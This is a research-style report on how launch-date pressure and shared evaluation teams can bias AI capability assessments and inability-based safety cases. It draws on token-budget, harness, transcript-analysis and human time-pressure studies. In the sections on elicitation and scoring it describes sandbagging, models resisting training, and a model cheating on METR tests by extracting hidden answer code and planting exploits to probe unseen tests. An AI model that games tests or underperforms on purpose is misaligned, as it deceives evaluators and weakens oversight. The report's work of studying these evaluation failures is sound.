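# Release pressure and shared evaluation teams as common causes of error in AI capability assessments

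## Inability arguments and the claims they depend on

AI developers test their most capable models before release, partly to find out whether those models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. When the tests turn up little, the developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause serious harm. That conclusion depends on many smaller claims about which dangers matter, how well the tests imitate them and how hard the testers tried. Any of these claims may be wrong, and a launch date that leaves too little time, or a single team that does most of the testing, might weaken all of them at once. The developer would then be more confident than the evidence allows. Researchers have written out the claims in detail for one danger, cyberattacks, in the form of a safety case.

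### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and defence have followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective might be that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. Besides reporting good test results, the developer must explain why they show that the system is safe enough, and the system is treated as unsafe until that explanation is convincing.

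*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, using the example of protecting a diamond from a robber. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety (deference). An inability argument for an AI model is that the model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, even with its safeguards removed. A model's refusal to help an attacker does not support such an argument if the model could help once someone had trained the refusals away.

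In 2024 developers relied mainly on inability arguments (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*). By the autumn of 2026 they had given them up for some dangers. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as Critical for cyber capabilities under its own safety framework (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), so it has to rest its case for those models on safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports its tests and release decision, Anthropic accepts that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still argues from inability at a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts who could develop a new weapon, though it holds that judgement "with some uncertainty".

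### The cyber template, level by level

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof-of-concept inability argument for an imaginary model. It starts from the broad claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this down into claims narrow enough for a test score to support. Some steps split a claim into parts, which works only if the parts cover the whole claim. Others replace a claim about the world with a claim about a test, which works only if the test resembles the world. Each step therefore depends on a further claim, and several of these are only assumptions.

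The top claim splits into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Evaluators cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the novel branch relies on promises about what happens after release: monitoring for new kinds of attack, revising the safety case if one appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that this branch links its claim, "no risk of novel cyberattack", directly to pieces of evidence, with no argument connecting them.

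For conventional attacks, the developer first chooses threats, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technically minded person without security training, such as a data analyst, uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the model provides uplift, raising this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to cover at least the easiest threats, reasoning that a model that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

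The template next uses proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the dangerous activity. These are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers finding weaknesses and the other covers exploiting them. To set a pass mark for each, the evaluators have to know how a non-expert and an apprentice would score using only internet search. Experiments with real people are the best way to learn this, although volunteers may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers.

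The evaluators then choose the test setups, in which the model may work alone, work with a person who gives hints, or help people attempt the tasks. The claims are only now specific enough for a test to settle. One such claim is that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the weakness-finding tasks in one setup. The scores support that claim, and an independent review should catch mistakes in running or interpreting the test.

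A low score may still understate a model's ability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools or further training. Goemans and colleagues write that it can fall short because the testers put in too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the most demanding standard they describe, evaluators write prompts, add tools and supporting software, train the model on worked examples, and repeat, with no set end date, until the spurious failures stop and further effort brings little gain.

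### Six subclaims

Leaving aside the novel branch, which concerns monitoring after release, the template reduces to six subclaims:

1. The developer chose the right threats.
2. The proxy tasks represent those threats.
3. The pass marks are right.
4. The tests ran correctly.
5. Elicitation was sufficient.
6. The result holds for the released version.

All six must hold for the main claim to follow. Goemans and colleagues do not state the last one explicitly. It comes from Clymer and colleagues, who require that the model stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. It must also cover the period before release, since a developer may continue training a model after giving testers their copy. In a recent example, METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, received an early version of the model that became Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports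 that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A weak score from a stronger copy still supports an inability argument about the released model, but a weak score from a weaker copy would not.

Balesni and colleagues arrive at similar requirements for a different danger, AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals. They require complete coverage of harmful capabilities, tasks that cover and resemble those capabilities, and sufficient elicitation. This agreement supports the list only mildly, because the papers cite one another and because Clymer and Tomek Korbak (a co-author of the template) also co-wrote the paper by Balesni and colleagues.

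The developer does most of the work. The table lists who normally produces the evidence, which outside checks researchers propose, and which defeaters the template contains. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or unsupported.

| Subclaim | Who produces the evidence | Proposed outside check | Defeaters in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | The developer's risk analysts, with expert advice | Review of the threat analysis, help from national cyber authorities | D3.1: governments may keep attack methods secret |
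| 2. Tasks | Evaluators | Outside validation, a common task standard | D5.1: commercial pressure may favour tasks the model does badly |
| 3. Pass marks | Evaluators, from human baselines and expert estimates | Outside validation | D5.2: combined scores may miss real ability |
| 4. Test runs | Evaluators | Independent review of results | None |
| 5. Elicitation | Evaluators | Independent review of transcripts, audits of the organisation | D8.1 to D8.3: unseen improvements elsewhere, attackers' better training data, models that resist training |
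| 6. Released version | The developer, by monitoring or forecasting (Clymer and colleagues) | Third-party auditors (Clymer and colleagues) | None |

Buhl and colleagues sketch a process for a developer's internal use in which a safety case team writes the argument, an internal review team evaluates and approves it, and the company's leadership decides on release. A board or a regulator can also make the decision. All of them are several steps from the tests, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that executives may have little technical background. Decision-makers see the conclusion and perhaps a confidence level, so a fault that runs through all the evidence is hard for them to notice.

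### Common cause, release pressure and shared teams

A common cause is one condition that makes several claims or checks more likely to fail together. Suppose a company brings a launch forward by two weeks. As a result, the analysts skip the final review of the threat list, and the evaluators reuse an old human baseline and stop elicitation while scores are still rising. None of these failures caused the others, and fixing one doesn't fix the rest.

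In a chain, by contrast, one failure causes the next. If the analysts overlook a threat, the evaluators build no tasks for it, nobody sets a pass mark, and the assessment gives a clean result because of the original oversight. Chains can also run from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 supports its judgement that the model falls short of CB-2 partly by noting that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of its disqualifying weaknesses. An error in the earlier judgement would carry over to the later one even without release pressure or a shared team. Because each level of the template depends on the one above, several bad subclaims in one assessment are weak evidence of a common cause. An investigator would have to show that the faults arose separately under the same condition.

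Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a general method for measuring confidence, to the template. They multiply the probabilities of the parts only on the assumption that the parts are independent, which is false if the parts share a common cause of error. Assurance 2.0 allows for doubts that affect many items of evidence, but the example they report from its inventors concerns minor doubts.

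Release pressure is commercial or competitive pressure to finish an assessment by a launch date. It often shows up as a short testing window, which is the time between testers' first access to a model and the release decision. A long window does not rule it out, because people who want a particular answer can still lean towards it when they have more time. A shared evaluation team is one group, or several groups using the same tools, managers and assumptions, that produces the evidence for several subclaims. Either can occur without the other. For example, a laboratory with no launch planned may give all its testing to one team of five, while three unconnected outside testers may each get only four days with a model before the release decision.

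Release pressure favours one answer, whereas a shared team's blind spots can cause errors in either direction. Evaluators who believe that models cannot do a certain kind of task may never test for it, while evaluators who overrate their own tasks may raise false alarms about every threat. Barrett and colleagues propose using internal and external challengers to find flaws in the safety case, and they cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. One reviewer credited the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of bias towards confirming the system's safety. This is a single anecdote, and it bears more on shared teams than on release pressure. A challenger who receives the safety case a week before launch works to the same deadline as the people who wrote it.

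### How far the pressure might reach

Two of the template's eight defeaters involve commercial incentives. D5.1 says that before release, evaluators may have incentives to pick tasks on which the model performs poorly, possibly because of commercial pressure to release the model. D2.2, on the novel branch, applies after release. The argument there requires someone to take a dangerous model offline, but developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market. Goemans and colleagues attach each defeater to its own claim and do not connect the two, although the same commercial interest could easily lie behind both.

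Barrett and colleagues asked fifty instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert, to estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. The estimates were 66 per cent for D5.1 and 67 per cent for D2.2, with little variation over ten runs. These figures deserve little weight because fifty copies of one model share its errors, so their agreement shows consistency but is only weak evidence of accuracy.

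Release pressure probably affects other parts of an assessment too. An inability argument relies on the model's failure to do something, and a test that nobody had time to finish properly can look much like a test that the model failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, which biases most evaluations towards underestimating the danger. Elicitation looks especially vulnerable to release pressure because, as Balesni and colleagues note, its strength often grows with the resources behind it. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for relying on tests at the point of release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. If most of the evidence comes from the last weeks before release,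 problems in those weeks can affect most of it.

A developer can choose threats, build tasks and set pass marks months before a model exists and reuse them for the next one, so a tight launch date need not affect subclaims 1 to 3. Running the tests, eliciting the model and checking the released version must wait until the model exists. Release pressure could still affect the earlier work through incentives, as D5.1 supposes, or where the pass mark is vague. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed it.

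The effect of rushed testing also depends on how far a model falls short of the dangerous capability. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers show a "margin of safety" by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was so weak that even hurried testers would have judged it harmless. Anthropic's admitted uncertainty about CB-2 suggests a much thinner margin, so modestly less effort on two or three subclaims could change the answer.

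## Experiments on testing time, effort and separate teams

Rushed work misleads a developer only if the missing work would have changed the result. Some researchers have measured how much scores change when testers use more computing power, change their tools or read the results more closely, and others have had people work under time pressure. Relating these experiments to a safety case requires tracing how a short testing window and a shared evaluation team affect each of the six subclaims.

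### What a short testing window removes

Evaluators can choose the threats, tasks and pass marks before a model exists, so a short testing period mostly takes away their chance to revise them. Suppose a new model is unexpectedly good at writing fraudulent emails. Given a month, the analysts could add a phishing threat and the evaluators could build tasks for it. In four days, they would probably run only the tests they had planned, and the model would look safer than it is.

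Time pressure affects pass marks differently. Goemans and colleagues describe experiments in which people attempt the tasks as expensive and methodologically challenging, so a hurried team will reuse an old baseline or ask experts to guess how an apprentice would score. It may also skip checking whether a score just below the pass mark is really reassuring. These mistakes can make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is. Experts who overrate apprentices set the mark too high, so a dangerous model scores below it, while experts who underrate them set it too low and cause a false alarm.

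Testing an agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own, produces a transcript of each attempt as well as a pass rate. Evaluators read the transcripts to find out whether a tool broke, the model refused the task or the model cheated. If nobody has time to read them, refusals and broken tools look like a lack of ability, and cheating looks like skill.

Evaluators elicit capabilities in rounds and keep a change only if it raises the score, so a team that stops after two rounds will nearly always report a lower score than one that stops after ten.

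A tight schedule may also leave no time to repeat the tests on a model's final version. Press reports in 2025 described OpenAI relying on tests of earlier versions. Later training usually makes a model more capable, so such tests tend to underestimate the final version.

A short testing window can also make a developer more cautious. A developer without time to show that a model lacks a capability can assume that the model has it and rely on safeguards instead. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative pass marks, so that a model that passes does not turn out to have a dangerous ability when elicitation improves. Evaluators who follow this advice knowingly accept some false alarms.

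### What a shared team adds

A shared team brings the same habits to every subclaim, whatever the schedule. If its testing software cuts off long attempts, scores drop on every set of tasks. More elicitation will not reveal the fault, because the team tests its improved prompts in the same software. The team's beliefs also affect every subclaim. Evaluators who doubt that models can carry out a long, multi-step attack will probably stop eliciting early, and a low score will not surprise them. Reviewers who see only the team's write-up are unlikely to catch a fault that the team missed.

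Outside testers can also inherit the developer's blind spots. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it made several checks to avoid badly underestimating the model. Many of these relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed any elicitation technique and that there was no reason to think the model was especially prone to hiding its abilities. If OpenAI's staff had overlooked a technique, METR could easily have overlooked it too.

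Time pressure may also make a team hold more firmly to what it already believes. Ask and Granhag (2007) found that criminal investigators under time pressure stuck to their initial beliefs when they judged witness testimony, and Hernandez and Preston (2013) reported something similar for jurors deciding on a verdict. An evaluator who expects a model to be weak might likewise read an ambiguous transcript as a sign of weakness on the evening before a launch, though neither experiment involved technical testing.

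### How scores change with token budgets

Tokens are the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. Evaluators cap how many tokens an agent may use in one attempt, which keeps tests affordable. When the agent reaches the cap, the attempt counts as a failure even if the agent was close to an answer.

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published an experiment run with the security company Irregular. AISI raised the limit on some of its private cyber tests to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular raised the limit on some of its own to 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra budget than older ones.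 AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million, which could put it above a pass mark.

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given probability. For the strongest recent models and an 80 per cent chance of success, the estimate on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. A cap affects the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model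 finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An attack on critical infrastructure probably involves long tasks of this sort, so a low cap is most likely to hide the ability that must be absent for the inability argument to hold.

The gains are smaller outside cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models five tests from other fields and compared scores at a typical published budget with scores at a much larger one. Each model attempted each task ten times. In half of the attempts, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it was also told whether the answer was right or, on the medical test, how many points it had earned.

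| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
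| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

Typical budgets for the two software tests are already large, so raising them helps little. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, it found gains of about 25 per cent on the same two tests. The effect of a low budget therefore depends heavily on where the testers would otherwise have stopped. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely.

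On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, which most resemble the proxy tasks in the cyber template, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and most of her colleagues work at AISI, and the three publications share much of their cyber data, so they count as one body of evidence. Irregular's separate tests support the same conclusion.

The scoring method McFadyen and colleagues used also favors the models. In the five non-cyber tests, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and received credit for its best one. When they scored only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most of the tests. Repeated attempts are realistic for cyber tasks because attackers can often tell whether a break-in has worked. On tasks without such feedback, the same method could make a model look more useful than it would be in practice.

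Other researchers found less benefit from larger budgets, even in cyber tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. This could still be consistent with AISI's finding that each doubling adds about the same small amount to the success rate, since going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens takes more than four doublings. The model may also have reached its limit, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to have done on AISI's simulated network attack.

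*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examined completed attempts to work out which would have succeeded with a lower budget. Success on Cybench rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, a defensive security test, a larger budget did not meaningfully improve results, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens used in the DeepSeek runs. Most of this evidence supports the narrower claim that evaluators who set low budgets risk understating what capable models can do on long offensive tasks.

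A large token budget does not in itself require a long testing window. McFadyen and colleagues matched 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench to a time limit of 3.3 hours. At that pace, which will vary by model and task, a 50-million-token attempt would take about 23 hours. Evaluators can run different tasks in parallel, and AISI paid around $10 on average for an attempt at the 50-million-token limit, so one full pass through a set of tests could fit into a few days. Evaluators cannot always save time by replacing one long attempt with many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that this worked worst on tasks where the model has to build on its own earlier steps, such as terminal tasks. A round of elicitation also includes reading the failures and changing the setup, so a week might allow only a handful of rounds on the hardest tasks.

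Nobody has a firm rule for how many rounds are enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sees no clear boundary, because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and suggests matching the effort a motivated attacker would make. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Without an agreed stopping point, testing can easily end simply because the launch date has arrived. Goemans and colleagues allow less thorough elicitation when the attacker is unsophisticated, so a short testing window should weaken a claim about data analysts less than a claim about a national intelligence agency.

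### One model, two harnesses

The design of a test's harness, the software that presents a task to a model and carries out the model's actions, can matter more than the token budget. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which builds tests for AI systems, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

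The adapter runs scored higher than the Standard harness runs and, on the games solved on both, used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness. More testing time on the Standard harness would probably not have closed the gap, because closing it required knowing which settings to change.

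OpenAI had found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8 per cent. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate a low score on a public test of intelligence. But a low score on a test of cyberattack skills makes a launch easier, so people under release pressure have much less reason to investigate it.

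Puzzle games have little to do with dangerous capabilities, so a 37-point gap on them doesn't show how large the gap would be on a cyber test. The episode is still evidence that a separate team is not always the better tester, because an outsider with a generic harness would have missed ability that OpenAI's engineers knew how to bring out. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models fairly, but an inability argument has to account for the adapter score, since an attacker can use any settings that the developer offers its customers.

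Mixing the two harnesses can cause undue alarm by exaggerating the progress from one model to the next. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent without saying that the figures came from different harnesses. An executive who sees only the headline scores could make the same mistake.

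### Deciding what counts as success

Even with a fixed budget and harness, evaluators have to decide how to score what the model did. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software task suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer, and in another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

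METR normally marks cheating as failure. That rule gave a 50 per cent time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave an estimate of more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer.

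METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It therefore relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it to conclude that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the post, though METR writes that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

METR's usual rule would be hard to defend for a cyber assessment, because attackers do not care whether a break-in follows the rules, and a model that gets into the scoring system has shown some of the skill under test. Still, counting the attempt as a success can exaggerate how well the model does the intended task. Evaluators can settle the matter by reading the transcripts, repairing the tasks and running them again, but they may not have time to do so before launch. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating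 may become a larger threat to evaluations as models improve, and it considers AI-based transcript analysis increasingly valuable.

Reading transcripts closely can reveal ability that pass rates miss. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts by agents based on nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30 per cent. Several often gave up on difficult tasks. Two used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one in every turn. Some of this behaviour may reflect a lack of ability, but refusals do not, and the pass rate counts both as failures.

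Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected similar faults from many evaluations. A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on HCAST, a METR task set, by 16 per cent, and overly strict marking lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result on another test by 17 per cent. In their own study of τ-Bench Airline, a simulated airline help desk, errors and ambiguities in the tasks understated agents' performance by nearly 50 per cent on a strict measure of consistency. They also list cases where scores were inflated because agents found answers to capture-the-flag challenges in online blogs, read later versions of the code they were meant to write, or altered the evaluation code to report success. Answers to an old task set are especially likely to be online, so a team that reuses one to save time may overstate a model's ability.

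### People working against the clock

Experiments with human testers and auditors distinguish effectiveness (how much people find) from efficiency (how much they find per hour). People under time pressure usually become more efficient, but it is less clear whether they also become less effective.

*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) summarises an experiment by McDaniel in which 179 professional auditors worked more efficiently but less effectively under time pressure. Auditing is probably the closest human parallel to a safety assessment, since auditors also look for problems in evidence. A programming experiment with only ten participants likewise found less effort and more errors under time pressure.

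Their own experiment found little harm from time pressure. Fifty-four software engineering students at Aalto University in Finland read a specification for a cash machine or an online shop, wrote test cases for it and recorded any defects they found in it. Most took part twice, once under time pressure and once without, which gave 97 observations. To create the pressure, the researchers multiplied the students' marks by a factor that fell from 1.8 for finishing in five minutes to 0.2 for taking 85. Students under pressure were much more efficient at writing test cases (an effect size, Cohen's d, of 1.28) and moderately more efficient at finding defects (0.65). The researchers found no statistically significant loss of effectiveness, and no sign that the students felt more frustrated or thought they had done worse.

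With so few participants, a modest loss could have gone undetected. The pressure also differed from that of a launch date, because the students could take longer if they accepted a lower mark, whereas testers run out of time when the launch arrives. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend only moderate pressure, for limited periods, on well-structured and straightforward tasks. Running a prepared set of tests fits that description fairly well, but elicitation does not, because it depends on working out why a model failed and inventing something better. Specialist evaluators may cope better with time pressure than students would. In studies that Mäntylä and colleagues review, knowledgeable accountants performed better under time pressure while those with little knowledge performed worse, and chess masters' moves deteriorated less than weaker players' did.

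*Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* (2018) reports two controlled experiments with 87 graduate students, which measured the percentage of the correct test cases that each student identified. Time pressure significantly affected the students' actual performance but had no significant effect on how well they thought they had done, and the researchers concluded that testers overestimate themselves. If evaluators behave similarly, a rushed team may report low scores as confidently as a team that had enough time. Executives reading its safety case would then be unable to tell from the stated confidence that the testing had been rushed.

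### Separate teams and shared mistakes

More people can partly make up for less time. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013), in *More testers*, had 130 students test software by hand, some in a fixed two-hour slot and others with as long as they needed. Five testers with the two-hour limit, working 10 hours in total, found 71 per cent more defects than one tester without a limit who worked 9.9 hours. Different people noticed different defects, though someone had to remove duplicate and invalid reports afterwards. A developer with little time for testing might therefore do better to split the work among several small groups than to give it all to one.

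Comparing the work of separate groups can also show how much a result depends on who produced it. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and their co-authors, 29 research teams used the same dataset to test whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card for dark-skinned and light-skinned players, ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences, which came from reasonable choices about how to analyse the data.

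A single team would have published one of these answers, with a confidence interval that didn't account for the others. The same could happen with a dangerous-capability test, where evaluators make many such choices. A single team can still show part of the spread if it reports several analyses, as METR did with its three estimates for Sol. But disagreement between teams doesn't show which answer is right, and a manager under release pressure could choose the most convenient one. Comparisons between models are also unreliable when separate teams test them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) makes this point about scaffolds, the tools and prompts that evaluators build around a model. If one team measures model A with its best scaffold and another measures model B with its own, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the scaffolds.

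Separate teams may also make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile-defence system, working separately from the same specification. They ran every version on a million random inputs. Each version was very reliable alone, but two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Some inputs were hard for everyone, and programmers who had never spoken to one another made mistakes on the same ones.

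Two evaluation teams could likewise both miss a capability because nobody yet knows how to elicit it, or because they follow the same convention. AISI found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field typically allows in cyber tests, so separate organisations that followed common practice would have understated the same models' capabilities. Still, the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment mostly failed on different inputs, and an extra team is useful if its errors overlap only partly with the first team's. It is more useful if it also uses its own tools and tasks. Its incentives matter as well. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors, which neither of these studies did.

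### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the calendar time evaluators had with a frontier model and counted the capabilities they missed. A direct test would give the same model to several comparable teams, some for four days and some for six weeks, and compare their findings with whatever anyone learned about the model over the following year. That record would still be incomplete, because any capability not yet discovered would count as absent.

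A developer could run a less expensive study using its own records. *Beyond Success Rate* applies lower budgets to attempts that have already finished, and the developer could apply earlier deadlines in the same way. If evaluators logged every round of elicitation, they could look up the score on the fifth, tenth and twentieth days and see how often the model crossed a pass mark only after the company's preferred launch date.

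## What probability theory says about a shared cause

An inability argument holds only if all its subclaims hold, so a developer that is fairly sure of each one may still have good reason to doubt the whole. The simplest way to estimate the probability that they all hold is to multiply their individual probabilities, but this assumes the subclaims are independent, which is wrong if one launch date or one team affects them all. Correcting for the shared cause raises the estimated probability that all the subclaims are true, but it also raises the estimated probability that several checks meant to catch the same problem will all miss it.

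### Two rules for combining subclaims

An assessor who is 90 per cent confident in a subclaim thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of being true. The remaining 10 per cent is the assessor's doubt.

Take two subclaims, A and B. The chance that both hold is the chance that A holds, multiplied by the chance that B holds when A does:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Subclaims A and B are independent if learning that A holds does not change the probability of B, so that P(B given A) = P(B). The probability that both hold is then P(A) × P(B), and each further independent subclaim adds another factor. Under this product rule, two independent subclaims that each have a 90 per cent chance of holding have an 81 per cent chance of both holding.

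Suppose the main claim is true exactly when subclaims A and B are both true, and each subclaim is false in 10 per cent of cases. At least one of them is then false in at most 20 per cent of cases, and in fewer if some cases overlap, because adding the two figures counts the overlap twice. Doubt in the main claim is therefore at most the sum of the doubts in the subclaims, so confidence is at least 80 per cent. Confidence is also at most 90 per cent, because the main claim can never be more certain than its weakest subclaim.

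The product rule requires the subclaims to be independent, while the sum of doubts holds however they are connected. Barrett and colleagues state that both calculations assume independence, but the sum of doubts is exact under a different condition, that no two subclaims can be false together. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method that Barrett and colleagues were applying, list the sum of doubts as needing "no dependency assumptions" in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). An early account of the method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), already limited the product rule to independent subclaims. For other subclaims, it recommended Bayesian networks, which model the connections between claims.

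### Seven components at 99.3 per cent

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a small piece of the cyber template, from the branch on novel attacks. It claims that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the company withdraws the model within one more day. Four side-claims state the assumptions behind the reasoning, for a total of seven components.

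With made-up figures for the seven components, the product rule gave a confidence of about 0.2. The sum of doubts gave a negative number, which was rounded up to zero. Suppose instead that an assessor has the same confidence, p, in each component and wants 95 per cent confidence overall. The product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27 per cent. The sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is 99.29 per cent. The two rules nearly agree because, when doubts are small, there is little overlap to count twice.

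Barrett and colleagues consider 99.3 per cent extremely difficult to achieve for any of these components, and a full safety case has many more than seven. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) found an average of 110 pieces of evidence per case in six published cases from other fields. If a main claim depended on 110 independent items, each would have to be about 99.95 per cent certain for the claim to reach 95 per cent.

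Under both rules, adding a relevant but slightly doubtful claim lowers a team's score, even if the claim makes the case more thorough. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They still multiply where each subclaim builds on the one before, as in their example of the seven-day claim. Staff can revise the safety case only for an attack that someone has detected, so the estimate for revision is already conditional on detection. The product is then exact because the assessor has supplied P(B given A), not P(B).

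The six subclaims of an inability argument must also all hold, so the assessor can multiply their probabilities too, as long as the calculation allows for dependence between them. Barrett and colleagues note that detection, revision and withdrawal are not fully independent, because they may share a budget, a team and the same research insights. They are writing about staff who respond to incidents, but the point applies at least as well to evaluators who build the tasks, set the pass marks and elicit the model. Barrett and colleagues do not calculate how much difference the dependence makes.

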